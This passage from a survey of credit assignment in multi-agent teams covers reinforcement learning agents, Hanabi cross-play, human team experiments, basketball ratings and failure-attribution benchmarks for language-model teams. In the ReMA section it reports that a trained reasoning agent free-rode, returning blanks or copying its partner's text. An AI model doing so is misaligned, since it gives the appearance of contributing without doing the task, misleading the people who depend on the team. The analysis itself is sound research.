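Other methods use ratings instead of a rerun. SEPO, a second method from Li and colleagues, has the Thinker and the Solver rate themselves and each other, and uses the ratings to adjust a reward that depends mainly on whether the answer was right. A higher rating raises an agent's reward after a right answer and lowers it after a wrong one. That makes sense if the ratings measure how much influence an agent had, but if they measure the quality of its work, the better agent gets more of the blame for a wrong answer. In a test with two different models, SEPO scored 87.4% on MATH500, compared with 87.2% for a shared reward.

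In *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) train agents in grid worlds and similar environments. They give a language model the situation before and after a step, and it labels whether an agent's action helped the team, from that agent's point of view. A separate network learns a score from these labels, and the agent's reward is the change in that score. They report that their agents learned faster and earned higher returns than agents trained with other methods.

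Some methods have the model assume that the teammate will act in the best possible way, so that an agent doesn't learn to compensate for a lazy partner. If two agents must press two switches, each gets credit for heading to its own switch even if the other wanders off. This may well be good for training, but the credit reflects what the action would contribute with an ideal teammate, and the actual team may have gained nothing from it.

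### Checking the credits themselves

All the gains so far are in the team's results. To check whether the credits are accurate, researchers need an independent measurement of what the credits are meant to estimate. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) obtain one in *The Trace Is the State* by running the task to the end with alternative messages.

Their basic team has a Reasoner, which writes a plan, and an Actor, which writes the solution. Their method, C3, assigns credit to the Reasoner's plan as follows.

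1. Restore the text as it stood just before the Reasoner wrote.
2. Sample several plans from the Reasoner's own policy.
3. Have the rest of the team finish the task several times from each plan, and average the rewards.
4. Subtract the average reward of the other plans from each plan's average.

Suppose four plans are each tried four times and lead to 4, 2, 2 and 0 right answers. Each plan's credit is its success rate minus the average success rate of the other three. The first plan's credit is therefore 1 − (0.5 + 0.5 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.67, the middle two receive zero and the last receives −0.67.

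Chen and colleagues tested this on a model with fixed weights, so that training couldn't affect the result. As a reference, they ranked the plans using 16 continuations per plan. Two such rankings had a correlation of 0.73, which is roughly the best any method could be expected to reach. C3 with four continuations had a correlation of 0.69 with the reference, while a critic trained on the same runs had 0.29. This is direct evidence that C3's credits are a better guide than the critic's to which of several plans helps this team most.

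In a separate experiment, a two-agent team trained with C3 beat MAGRPO, a method that gives every decision in a run the same score, by 8.28 points on MATH500 over five training seeds. This result is consistent with the ranking test, though the ranking test would have been just as informative if the training had failed.

C3's individual credits are still noisy. Chen and colleagues derive a formula for the error and find that measured errors stay close to it in teams with 2 to 10 decision points. If there are four plans with four continuations each, and the team gets the task right half the time whatever the plan, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.29. A credit of 0.67 in one run is therefore a little over two standard deviations from zero.

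They also criticise methods that remove an agent, because removal measures the value of the agent's presence, while C3 measures the value of a particular message. Suppose the Actor succeeds 80% of the time with a good plan, 40% with a poor one and 50% with none, and the Reasoner writes good and poor plans equally often. Comparison with no plan gives the good plan a credit of 0.3 and the poor plan −0.1. Comparison with the average plan, which succeeds 60% of the time, gives them 0.2 and −0.2. Both methods place the good plan 0.4 above the poor one, but each plan's credit is 0.1 higher when the comparison is with no plan, and adding more runs would not remove that difference.

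Which level is right depends on the claim. C3's credits for a set of plans with equal numbers of continuations always add up to zero, so they can't show whether the team needs a Reasoner. Removing it can, provided that the Actor copes normally with the gap. (In one of SHARP's masked runs, the planner noticed that the tool's response was missing and fell back on a guess.)

C3 also requires the text to contain everything that affects what happens next. Zhang proves that if something relevant is hidden, the text may not even be enough to determine whether an action helped or harmed. Suppose an agent searches the web on half of all days, depending on a condition that the record omits, and the team succeeds every day. If skipping the search would have caused failure on the days when the agent searched, and searching would have done no harm on the other days, then searching raises the success rate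 by 50 percentage points. But the record would be identical if searching would have caused failure on the days when the agent didn't search, and skipping would always have been safe, in which case searching lowers the success rate by 50 points.

*CASI* checks its credits against recomputed Shapley values. It divides credit among five search queries that one model writes for the same request, not among separate agents. For each of 1,200 requests to an advertising system, the researchers replayed the auction at least three times for each of the 31 non-empty groups of queries. In 64% of pairs, the two queries together were worth less than the sum of their separate values, which suggests a lot of redundancy.

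They then compared these Shapley values with credits from the less compute-intensive evaluator used in training. They subtracted each request's average credit and measured the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two resulting lists have the same proportions and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Credit rule | Median similarity to recomputed Shapley values |
|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.42 |
| Each query alone | 0.39 |
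| Banzhaf index | 0.38 |
| Removing one query from the full set | 0.23 |

Even the best rule agrees only moderately with the reference. Removal does worst, partly because the evaluator is especially poor at predicting what one more query adds to the other four. Rerunning the real system after removing a member, as SHARP does, would avoid that error but would still give redundant members too little credit.

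Accuracy and return were only loosely connected in the training results. Over five seeds, policies trained with Shapley credits reached an average auction value of 66.7, compared with 55.0 for those trained with each query's value alone and 43.3 for those trained on the shared reward, which was well below the model's 60.3 before this training. The first two methods differed by 11.7 in auction value but by only 0.04 in similarity, and the difference in similarity disappeared with a second evaluator. Someone who saw only the auction values would probably have guessed that the Shapley credits were far more accurate.

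### A lazy role in a language-model team

Lazy agents also appear when language models take turns, even though an idle turn might be expected to hurt the next agent. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied ReMA, which trains two agents on the correctness of the final answer. A meta-thinking agent plans and checks progress, and a reasoning agent carries out the steps. After training, the reasoning agent often returned a blank, or just copied or summarised what the meta-thinking agent had written.

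To measure this, they blocked the model's attention to one message and recorded how much its predictions for the next message changed. Both roles had a substantial influence before training, but afterwards the reasoning agent's influence was much smaller than its partner's. Although the division of labour had changed a great deal, accuracy on MATH500 fell only from 75.0% to 74.4%, a difference of three problems out of 500.

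An agent's influence on the next message can differ from its contribution to the result, since a confident mistake can be very influential. An agent that checks its partner's work and rarely finds errors may have little influence on most turns but still prevent some failures. Here, the blanks and copies make laziness the more plausible explanation.

Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training formula, which divides each turn's update by the number of turns in the run. If a two-turn run and a four-turn run both succeed, the first turn has a weight of 1/2 in the shorter run and 1/4 in the longer one, so training favours the shorter run. Early in training, runs with a lazy agent tended to be shorter. They also say that short failures get a smaller penalty than long ones, but the formula appears to imply the opposite, because the same weights would discourage the first action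 more strongly in a failed two-turn run. Removing the factor reduced the laziness but didn't end it, so they also reward influence, averaged over similar messages from different runs. They call this measure Shapley-inspired, but it doesn't compare different groups of agents.

The record shows that after this training, with this reward and this partner, the reasoning agent did little that affected the next turn. It doesn't establish a general disposition to free-ride. Both roles run on the same weights, so the network that contributes little as the reasoning agent does nearly all the work as the meta-thinking agent. An instruction to avoid trivial replies also narrowed the gap in influence, and accuracy was then 75.6%. The reasoning agent may have learned to do little because this partner did the reasoning anyway, and it might behave differently with a partner that left the work to it.

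## Experiments that change who is on the team

Pairing the lazy reasoning agent with a different partner is the simplest way to test whether it would then do more. By moving agents between teams, an analyst can sometimes work out each agent's contribution from the teams' scores alone, without rewinding a simulator or inspecting any agent's policy. This requires an assumption about how the members' contributions combine.

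### Solving for each member's contribution

The simplest assumption is that a team's score is the sum of a fixed contribution from each member. Suppose A, B and C play in pairs, and AB scores 5, AC scores 4 and BC scores 3. Adding the first two scores gives 2A + B + C = 9, and subtracting the third leaves 2A = 6. So A contributes 3, B 2 and C 1.

All three teams are necessary. Without BC, the contributions could be 3, 2 and 1, or 4, 1 and 0, or even 103, −98 and −99. The analyst can raise A's contribution by any amount t and lower B's and C's by t without changing either of the remaining scores, so more games by AB and AC wouldn't help.

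The general rule uses a table with one row per team and one column per agent. Each entry is 1 if the agent was on the team and 0 if not. The scores determine every agent's contribution if and only if the table's *rank* equals the number of agents, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others. Two agents who always appear together have identical columns, so the scores determine only their joint contribution.

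Testing as many teams as there are agents isn't always enough to determine each agent's contribution. If four agents play as AB, BC, CD and DA, there are four scores for four unknown contributions, but raising the contributions of A and C by t and lowering those of B and D by t changes none of the scores. One game by AC would remove the ambiguity.

Even with full rank, the size of each contribution depends on what a team would score with nobody in it. If every pair gets 2 points regardless of who is in it, the contributions in the first example are 2, 1 and 0 instead of 3, 2 and 1. As long as all the teams are the same size, the scores fit both accounts equally well, and A contributes 1 point more than B in both.

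Scoring three agents in pairs can't test whether their contributions add up, because some set of contributions fits any three scores. Suppose A and B have a private arrangement that adds 2 to their joint score. AB now scores 7, and the solved contributions of A, B and C become 4, 3 and 0. A and B each gain a point that looks like individual merit, and C loses a point because it has no part in the arrangement.

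Adding a fourth agent, D, makes it possible to test whether contributions are additive. If they are, the sums of team rewards AB + CD, AC + BD and AD + BC must be equal, since each includes every agent once. If D contributes nothing, all three sums are 6 without the private arrangement between A and B. With it, AB + CD is 8 and the other two are still 6, so additivity fails. The test doesn't identify the pair responsible, because an arrangement between C and D would produce the same three sums.

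Outside the laboratory, people often change teams for their own reasons. *Teams* (Bonhomme, 2021) uses such moves to estimate how much each economist contributes to research output and each inventor to the quality of patents. The additive version of the model is a regression. When contributions interact, Bonhomme also assumes that people fall into discrete types. Strong researchers may also get the promising projects, in which case a simple regression gives them credit for the projects too.

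### Hanabi: a score that belonged to the pairing

Artificial agents are convenient for this kind of experiment because an analyst can copy them, stop their learning and have them play thousands of games with each partner. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, did this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. Players share a limited supply of hints about colours and numbers, and try to play the cards in order for a maximum score of 25.

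In *self-play*, an agent plays with the partner it trained with, while in *cross-play* it plays with an agent from a different training run. Hu and colleagues trained 12 models with each of four methods, using four network designs and three random seeds per design. Each pair of models then played 10,000 games.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD, the leading method at the time | 23.97 | 2.52 |
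| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

These results rule out additive contributions for the first method. If contributions were additive, an agent that scores 24 with a copy of itself would contribute 12, and any two such agents would score 24 together. Pairs of different SAD agents averaged 2.5, with a standard error of about a third of a point. The score of 24 therefore depended on particular pairings and the conventions they had developed during training.

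In one of those conventions, an agent hinted at a certain colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, but the partner from another run took the hint as an instruction to play its second card. Playing cards out of order three times ends the game, which is how the score collapses. Each agent plays almost perfectly with its own partner, but an observer of that game might mistake their mismatched conventions for incompetence in either agent.

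*Other-play* discourages arbitrary conventions by shuffling the colours separately for each agent during training. In Hu and colleagues' example game, two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the other is worth 0.9. Self-play agents settle on a 1-point lever and get the full point with their training partners, but two strangers choosing at random among the nine 1-point levers average only 0.11. Other-play agents choose the 0.9 lever, so they score slightly less in training but much more with strangers trained the same way.

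The choice of partners matters even after an agent has stopped learning. Hu and colleagues had 20 members of a board game club each play one game with the researchers' best other-play agent and one with an existing self-play agent. The members averaged 15.75 with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in random seed. Its good cross-play score therefore depended on partners with very similar training.

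Changing an agent's partners can also reverse the ranking of two methods. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that, in three-player Hanabi, other-play agents scored 23.98 in self-play, with the partners they trained with, and 17.36 in cross-play, with partners from separate training runs of the same method. Agents trained with the first level of the paper's own method, which avoids conventions, scored 20.52 in self-play and 20.41 in cross-play. But with Clone Bot, a program that imitates human players, they averaged only 13.10, against 12.18 for other-play agents. A small drop from self-play to cross-play shows that an agent works with others trained in the same way, but other kinds of partner have to be tested separately.

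### Where the strangers come from

The unfamiliar partners are usually agents trained by the same program with a different random seed. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) also pairs agents from different implementations of one method, trained on the card game Yokai with eight seeds each. It leaves out implementations that do badly in self-play. This is sensible for studying coordination between competent agents, but it means the average doesn't measure how well an agent copes with a weak partner.

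*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) provides standard sets of unfamiliar agents to test with. Each test scenario combines a *substrate* (the map, objects and physical rules) with a *background population* of other agents. The agents under test are the *focal population*. They may train in the substrate, but they don't encounter the background population until the test, and they can't learn during the test. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) has over 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios.

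Melting Pot's main score is the average return per focal agent, which can conceal differences within the group. If three focal agents earn 8 each and a fourth earns nothing, the score is 6, the same as if all four had earned 6. An analyst can check the individual returns in Melting Pot, but a shared team reward would leave no individual returns to check. To measure one agent's effect, the analyst would have to swap only that agent and keep the rest of the group and the background population the same.

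The 2021 paper also found that agents trained to maximise the collective reward were often less robust to unfamiliar partners than agents trained on their individual rewards. Laziness is one possible reason, since an agent that has learned to rely on hard-working teammates may be of little use to other partners. The scores alone can't show whether this happened.

Testing teams that mix agents from different training runs to varying degrees can help locate the cause of a drop in performance. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested teams of four in a hunting game, ranging from four agents trained together to four from different training runs. Agents that had invented their own signals did clearly worse as the teams became more mixed, while agents that didn't communicate were largely unaffected. This suggests that the signals were a main cause of the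 drop, but the paper cautions that mismatched coordination habits may also have contributed, and it could not separate their effect from the loss of communication.

Language models may depend less on private conventions. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 at Hanabi, and teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams that combined one Grok 3 Mini with one to four o4-minis scored between those averages, as they would if contributions added up. Perhaps both models learned similar ways of reading hints from human writing. The evidence comes from a single pair of models, and the paper calls it preliminary.

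Models that can talk freely have another advantage, because they can ask what a partner means. Research on *ad hoc teamwork* studies agents that must cooperate with unknown partners without prior coordination. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) observes that earlier work in this field often allowed no direct communication, or only a restricted set of known messages. In its benchmark, language models coordinate with unfamiliar partners in ordinary language. If one model asks a good question and the other answers clearly, both have helped clear up the misunderstanding, and a team score doesn't show how much credit each deserves.

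### People assigned to several teams at random

In *Team Players*, Weidmann and Deming (2021) ran a similar experiment on people to test whether some individuals consistently make their teams do better than the members' individual skills would predict.

1. Each participant worked alone on a memory task, a set of visual puzzles and a search for the maximum of an unknown function.
2. The researchers randomly assigned participants to teams of three, with up to four different teams per person over two visits.
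3. They predicted each team's results from its members' solo scores, and measured how far the team exceeded or missed the prediction.
4. For each person, they averaged these differences over all the teams that person had joined.

One random assignment would not have been enough. If Rosa's team beats its prediction once, the reason could be Rosa, one of her teammates or how the three got on. If her next three teams, each with different randomly chosen teammates, also beat their predictions, Rosa becomes a much more likely reason.

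The final sample had 255 people in 343 teams. After adjustment for solo skills, a person one standard deviation above average as a "team player" raised the team's performance by 0.129 standard deviations (p = 0.026), about 65% of the effect of an equal difference in task skill. Without the adjustment, the figure was 0.244, which measures the effect of having a better teammate for whatever reason.

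This is reasonably good evidence that such people exist, but much weaker evidence about who they are. Weidmann and Deming note that each person's score is noisy because it is based on only four teams. If everything else affecting a team's adjusted result had a standard deviation of 0.5, for example, averaging over four teams would halve this to 0.25, which is still about twice the 0.129 that the researchers are trying to detect. Only about a fifth of the variation in people's scores would then reflect real differences between them, and raising that share to four fifths would take about sixty teams per person.

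A check on a new task was inconclusive. Eighty-five teams also solved a code-breaking problem that was not used to calculate the individual scores. Teams with higher average scores did better, by 0.145 standard deviations for each standard deviation, but this difference could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.185). There was stronger evidence that teams with at least one member far above average did better (p = 0.041), but the researchers had not specified that comparison in advance.

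Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2024) have since randomly assigned managers to multiple teams, again controlling for individual skills. They define a good manager as one who consistently causes teams to produce more.

### Basketball: unstable estimates and a stabilising assumption

Basketball coaches change their line-ups often during a game, which gives analysts many overlapping teams. A player's *plus-minus* is the number of points by which his team outscored its opponents while he was on the court. This number is misleadingly high for a weak player who usually appears with strong ones. *Measuring How NBA Players Help Their Teams Win* (Rosenbaum, 2004) therefore describes an *adjusted plus-minus*, which estimates all the players' effects at once.

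Each row of data is a stretch of play without substitutions, and each season had more than 60,000 rows. The regression predicts the difference in points from who was playing, with a 1 for each player on the home team, a −1 for each on the away team and a 0 for everyone else. An equal amount added to every player's rating cancels out in every row, so the data can determine, at best, the differences between players' ratings.

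Those differences are often imprecise. Nine of the top twenty players on Rosenbaum's first list were surprising, and six of those nine had standard errors between 4.3 and 6.3 points per 100 possessions. He described the ratings as quite noisy and then combined them with conventional statistics such as rebounds and steals.

The individual effects of players who share most of their minutes are especially hard to separate. Two players might appear together in 90 stretches and separately in 5 each, with random variation of 5 points per stretch and everyone else's effect known. The standard error of their combined effect would be about 0.5 points, but the standard error of the difference between their effects would be about 3.2, because almost all the information about the difference comes from the ten stretches when they were apart.

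*Ridge regression* stabilises the estimates by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared ratings. Suppose two players always appear together and improve their team by 4 points. Ratings of 4 and 0, 2 and 2, or 10 and −6 fit the data equally well. Their squares add up to 16, 8 and 136, so ridge regression gives the players equal ratings, both shrunk slightly towards zero. The equal split comes entirely from the penalty, since the data are just as consistent with one player contributing all 4 points.

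Sill (2010), in *Improved NBA Adjusted +/- Using Regularization and Out-of-Sample Testing*, measured how much this helps. He fitted models to games played up to February 2009 and used them to predict the winning margins of games in March and April.

| Method | Seasons of data | Typical error in points | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average home advantage for every game | – | 12.58 | 0% |
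| Ordinary regression | 1 | 12.76 | Less than 0% |
| Ordinary regression | 3 | 12.01 | 8.8% |
| Ridge regression | 1 | 11.54 | 15.9% |
| Ridge regression | 3 | 11.47 | 16.9% |

With one season of data, ordinary regression did worse than ignoring the players. Sill thought shared minutes were only part of the reason. The model also estimates a separate number for nearly every player in the league from very noisy data, so its estimates reflect a good deal of luck.

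The ridge penalty amounts to assuming, before looking at any games, that players' ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 3 points. Sill found this assumption reasonable, and the penalty improved the predictions. But it can change an individual player's rating a lot. Adding it moved Steve Blake from the 22nd percentile to the 73rd on the same season of data.

Rankings remain uncertain even with ridge regression. *Lecture 5*, from a course on sports statistics, estimates ratings for 569 players and then repeats the calculation on 500 random resamples of the data. Shai Gilgeous-Alexander had the highest rating in the original data but came first in only 58 of the resamples, and the 95% interval for his rank ran from 1 to about 52. Some comparisons were more certain. A team that replaced Luka Dončić with Anthony Davis would do an estimated 3.4 points worse per 100 possessions,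 with an interval from 0.5 to 6.4.

Such intervals measure sampling variation but treat the penalty as given. Two players who always appear together would receive equal ratings in every resample, so the interval for the difference between them would run from zero to zero. An analyst who didn't check the rank of the data could then report with certainty that the two players contribute equally, when the data can't separate their contributions.

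A good way to test individual ratings is to use them to predict results for combinations that have never played before. Petridis and Pelechrinis (2026) report in *Lineup Regularized Adjusted Plus-Minus (L-RAPM)* that an NBA team uses more than 600 line-ups in a season, most of them very briefly. For line-ups that had not appeared earlier in the season, they added up the five players' ratings from the previous season. This predicted points per possession with about 5% less error than assuming that every line-up was average. Part of a player's effect therefore carries over to new teammates and a new season, though the improvement is small because points vary so much.

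### A stable average and what it leaves open

At best, these experiments support a claim about a stable average, which is how much the team's score changes when one member replaces another, across teammates drawn from a given population. The claim has to specify the population because the average depends on it. For example, one agent might score 24 with partners who share its conventions and 2 with everyone else, while another scores 12 with anybody. The first agent averages 13 and is the better choice if half the available partners share its conventions, but it averages only 4.2 if a tenth do. Averaging over groups with Shapley weights would not remove this dependence, since those groups also come from a particular pool of agents.

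Analysts can include interactions in the model, but then they need other assumptions. *Team for Speed* (2025) studies two-person bobsleigh teams, whose results depend on both members' skills and on an unobserved *affinity* between them, which isn't simply added to the skills. To separate skill from affinity, the paper assumes a form of statistical independence, and it acknowledges that widespread violations would undermine the results. The assumption could fail because athletes don't choose their partners at random, and the best may also be the quickest to find someone they work well with.

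The Hanabi tests measured *zero-shot* coordination, in which an agent has no time to adjust to a new partner, so they don't show how well it adapts. An agent that scores 5 in its first game with a stranger and 20 by the tenth may be a better teammate than one that always scores 12, but it would rank lower in a one-game test. Weidmann and Deming tried to minimise repeat pairings, although some people got the same teammates again by chance. Their experiment wasn't designed to show who improves most as teammates get to know each other.

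Some newer tests require agents to adapt to their partners. *ConventionPlay* (2026) pairs agents with unfamiliar partners that can follow only certain conventions, and an agent has to probe its partner to find out which ones. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), 119 people played one four-minute round with each of three agents. One, designed to adapt to its partner's strategy, earned significantly higher team scores than the other two. The reported statistics imply a moderate effect, with the choice of agent explaining about 6% of the variation in scores that other factors in the analysis did not explain.

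It is still unclear how well tests with artificial partners predict results with people. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that researchers rarely check this directly and describes a planned study in which 100 people will play alone and with four types of agent. The study will compare each person's results with their own baseline, so that it doesn't credit an agent with a player's skill.

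None of these designs can be used to identify a person's motives. Weidmann and Deming found some signs that good team players get their teammates to try harder. Teams with a good team player rushed the puzzle task 5% of the time, compared with 13% for other teams. In the memory task, where most teams had each member memorise different material, people also did slightly better when their teammates were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes. But Weidmann and Deming say their experiment was not designed to separate effort from better communication or joint problem-solving. Even if good team players do get their teammates to try harder, they might do so out of kindness, ambition or a wish to finish sooner.

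For an artificial agent, a consistently positive effect could likewise come from a better sensor, a habit learned in training or a preference for the team's success. As the work on inverse reinforcement learning showed, varied teammates can help narrow down an agent's preferences, but only if the analyst also records what the agent did with each of them. The regressions described here use only line-ups and scores.

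## Reading the records of language-model teams after a failure

A log is detailed but usually covers a single run, whereas a table of line-ups and scores covers many runs in little detail. After a failure, a developer reads the logged messages to find which agent went wrong and at which step. This is *failure attribution*, and its result is a responsibility claim. Because the reading is slow, researchers have begun to test whether language models can do it.

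### The earliest decisive error

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) define what most researchers in this area look for. They consider teams in which exactly one agent acts at each step. They test a mistake in a failed run as follows.

1. Keep everything before the mistake as it was.
2. Replace the mistake with a correct action.
3. Let the later steps change accordingly.

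A mistake is a *decisive error* if correcting it would make the run succeed. If there are several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the cause of the failure, and the agent that made it is the responsible agent.

This is a but-for test with a tie-break, and the tie-break can decide which agent is blamed. Suppose a team has to find the price of a train ticket. A searcher reports last year's price, a checker approves it without opening the source, and a writer submits it. Correcting either the searcher or the checker would have prevented the failure, so the rule assigns the blame to the searcher only because it acted first.

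*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes a failure to the earliest step at which it became inevitable. Under this rule the checker would be responsible, because the run is recoverable until the agent whose job is to catch the mistake misses its chance. Given the same facts about what happened and what each correction would have achieved, the two rules differ only in which of two sufficient corrections counts as the cause.

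Their formal definition is stricter than their explanation in words. Under it, failure is inevitable only if every feasible continuation fails. A language model that samples its text could notice an old mistake at almost any later step, so applied literally, the definition would make hardly any failure inevitable until the team submitted its answer or ran out of time. But in two of the three systems they studied, most of the labelled steps come early in the run. The annotators must have judged which recoveries they could reasonably expect, and that depends on what they took each agent's job to be.

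Sometimes no single correction is enough. If the team has to add up two fares and two searchers each get one wrong, correcting either fare still leaves the total wrong. Neither mistake is then a decisive error, although both are plain to see. (This is the both-needed game with both agents idle.)

Whether the definition has this gap depends on step 3, where Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions are adjusted "to ensure correctness". If this means that later mistakes are corrected too, then correcting the first fare also leads to the second correction, and the first mistake passes the test. But almost any first mistake would then pass, even a harmless one in a run that a later mistake ruined. If the later agents instead behave as they normally would, harmless mistakes fail the test, as they should, and some failures have no decisive error.

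### Labels made by reading

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 labelled failures from 127 teams. A program designed 126 of these teams, each for a particular question. The other is Magentic-One, a hand-built team whose members include a web browser, a file reader and an orchestrator that directs the others.

Three experts divided the logs among themselves. For each failure, they named one agent and one step, gave a reason, and noted whether they were unsure. Each expert was unsure about between 15% and 30% of their labels. The experts voted on the unsure cases and disagreed about some of them. They then discussed the unsure cases until everyone agreed, and each expert checked another's labels. The work took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure.

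Often several agents had made mistakes, and the experts had to select the most severe. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that severity can be subjective. Severity is also not part of their formal definition, which depends only on whether correcting a mistake would have been enough to prevent the failure and which such mistake came first. The experts read the records and discussed them to reach consensus, which makes labels more consistent. But nobody observed the corrected runs, so each label is still the experts' shared opinion about what a correction would have done.

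Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, try to reproduce the labels in three ways: reading the whole log at once, going through it one step at a time and stopping at the first mistake it saw, or repeatedly halving the log and keeping the half that seemed to contain the mistake. These are the percentages it got right when it also had the correct answer to the team's question.

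| Method | Generated teams: agent | Generated teams: step | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Whole log at once | 54.3 | 12.5 | 55.2 | 5.3 |
| One step at a time | 35.2 | 25.5 | 34.5 | 7.0 |
| Repeated halving | 44.1 | 24.0 | 51.7 | 6.9 |

Reading the whole log identified the right agent a little more than half the time, but for generated teams it identified the right step less often than guessing did. Reading one step at a time identified the right step more often but the right agent less often, perhaps because one false alarm ends the search. Without the task's correct answer, the step-by-step method identified the right agent in only 26.0% of the generated teams' failures, which is below chance.

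In Magentic-One runs of more than 90 steps, accuracy for the exact step fell close to zero. The results are more useful to a developer who only needs to know roughly where to look. Across all the Magentic-One failures, reading the whole log came within five steps of the labelled step 43% of the time.

All three methods also correctly identified the Magentic-One agent that was responsible most often. Errors about single runs can partly cancel over many runs, so a claim that the web-browsing agent is the team's weakest part may be sound even if half the individual verdicts are wrong. Identifying the agent most often responsible is a fairly easy test, though, because a method that named the busiest agent every time might also have passed.

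### Fuller records and reruns

Failures in Who&When are hard to attribute partly because the logs contain what the agents produced but not what they were given. Suppose a user asks for a city's population in 2019, and the orchestrator leaves out the year when it passes the question on. The searcher returns this year's figure. From the outputs alone, the searcher seems careless, but its prompt would show that it was never given the year. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When failures, a developer could not reliably attribute the failure from outputs alone.

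The TraceElephant benchmark contains 220 failures from three systems. It includes every prompt, the messages each agent could see, the tool results, and a working copy of the system for reruns. One of the systems is a single agent whose planning and tool-using parts count as separate components.

The table shows how well a language model did when it had the correct answer to each task and could look things up in the record as it worked.

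| What the model could use | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Full record and reruns | 67% | 33% |

The 76% improvement that the paper headlines is the relative change from 17% to 30%. Both figures come from the same failures and labels, so this is good evidence that the missing inputs matter. The score with outputs alone is also close to what Zhang and colleagues found, which suggests that TraceElephant's failures aren't simply easier.

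The gain from reruns is less certain. Judging by the percentages for each system, reruns added two correct steps in each of the three systems, or six out of 220 overall. A different random seed might easily produce a change of that size.

A single rerun is weak evidence because language models sample their text. Suppose a team succeeds in 30% of reruns with the mistake left in and in 60% with it corrected. It takes about 20 reruns of each kind before this 30-point difference amounts to two standard errors. The developer has then learned that the correction doubles the chance of success, but not whether it would have saved the run that failed, as in the example of the robot with the damaged load.

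Other methods look for structure in the record. According to Chen and colleagues, GraphTracer builds a graph of how information passed between agents and traces it back from the failure, while FAMAS replays the failed task repeatedly and compares the runs. A graph can rule out a mistake as the cause if no later step used it, but it can't show that a mistake changed the result just because it was passed on, since the team might have failed for another reason.

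Failures that begin early are the hardest to locate. In Magentic-One, accuracy in identifying the exact decisive step was 8% when that step came early and 52% when it came late. A bad plan may look reasonable until the searches based on it fail, whereas a late mistake often leaves a visible contradiction nearby. Most of Magentic-One's decisive steps come early.

### When experts disagree

Measuring accuracy against a single label assumes there is one right answer. Kim and colleagues (2026) reject this assumption in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. In their view, whether a step was a mistake depends on what the reader thinks the team should have done. One expert may expect the team to search the web first and treat an early attempt to write code as the error, while another may find the code acceptable and blame a later step.

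For the MP-Bench benchmark, three experts each examined all 289 logs independently. They could flag as many steps as they liked, and explained each choice. Of the steps that at least one expert flagged, all three flagged 16.2%, two flagged 27.8%, and only one flagged 56.1%.

Disagreement on this scale is a serious problem for any method meant to find the single responsible step, but it doesn't show that all the answers are defensible. An expert reading a 33-step log may simply miss a mistake, and a step that only one person flagged could be a subtle discovery or a false alarm. The percentages don't distinguish these cases, but the experts' written reasons could help to do so.

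The instructions given to annotators also affect how much they agree. Before any discussion, TraceElephant's annotators agreed fairly well, scoring 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures aren't directly comparable with MP-Bench's percentages, but TraceElephant's annotators had to choose one step under a stated rule, and a shared rule can settle cases that people would otherwise decide differently. This makes the labels more repeatable, but the rule is still a convention.

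Instead of asking for one label, MP-Bench ranks the steps by how many experts flagged them. A language model reads each log three times, and the steps it names are ranked in the same way. The two rankings are then compared using

(g₁/log₂ 2 + g₂/log₂ 3 + g₃/log₂ 4 + …) ÷ (the highest value this sum could have)

where gₖ is the number of experts who flagged the step in the model's k-th place. The measure is called *nDCG*, and here it stops after five places. If three experts flagged step 4, two flagged step 9 and one flagged step 12, a model that ranks them in that order scores 1. Swapping the first two gives 0.92, and finding only step 4 still gives 0.63 if the model puts it first.

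On this measure, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.58 for Magentic-One and 0.80 for generated teams, compared with 0.24 and 0.42 for random rankings. Combining models from different companies helped. On a version of the measure that gives more weight to unanimous steps, the best mix of three models scored 0.50 for Magentic-One, compared with 0.44 for the best single model.

In and colleagues conclude that language models are capable of failure attribution, and that earlier benchmarks made them look worse than they are. The first claim is plausible, since the models clearly find many of the steps that experts flag. The second is harder to establish, because the new measure gives partial credit and the models are newer than GPT-4o. A score of 0.58 can't be compared directly with an accuracy of 5%, because the two measure different things.

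They also point out that a model's repeated readings differ much as the experts' do, and see this as further evidence that several attributions are valid. This argument is weaker, because random guessing would also produce readings that differ.

A ranked list of steps with reasons is probably more useful to a developer than a single name, because the steps at the top are good places to start repairs. It is less useful for deciding whether a particular agent caused the failure. If three experts flag the same step, they agree that it was a mistake, but their agreement may not show whether correcting it would have prevented the failure.

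### Credit for everyone, blame for the first

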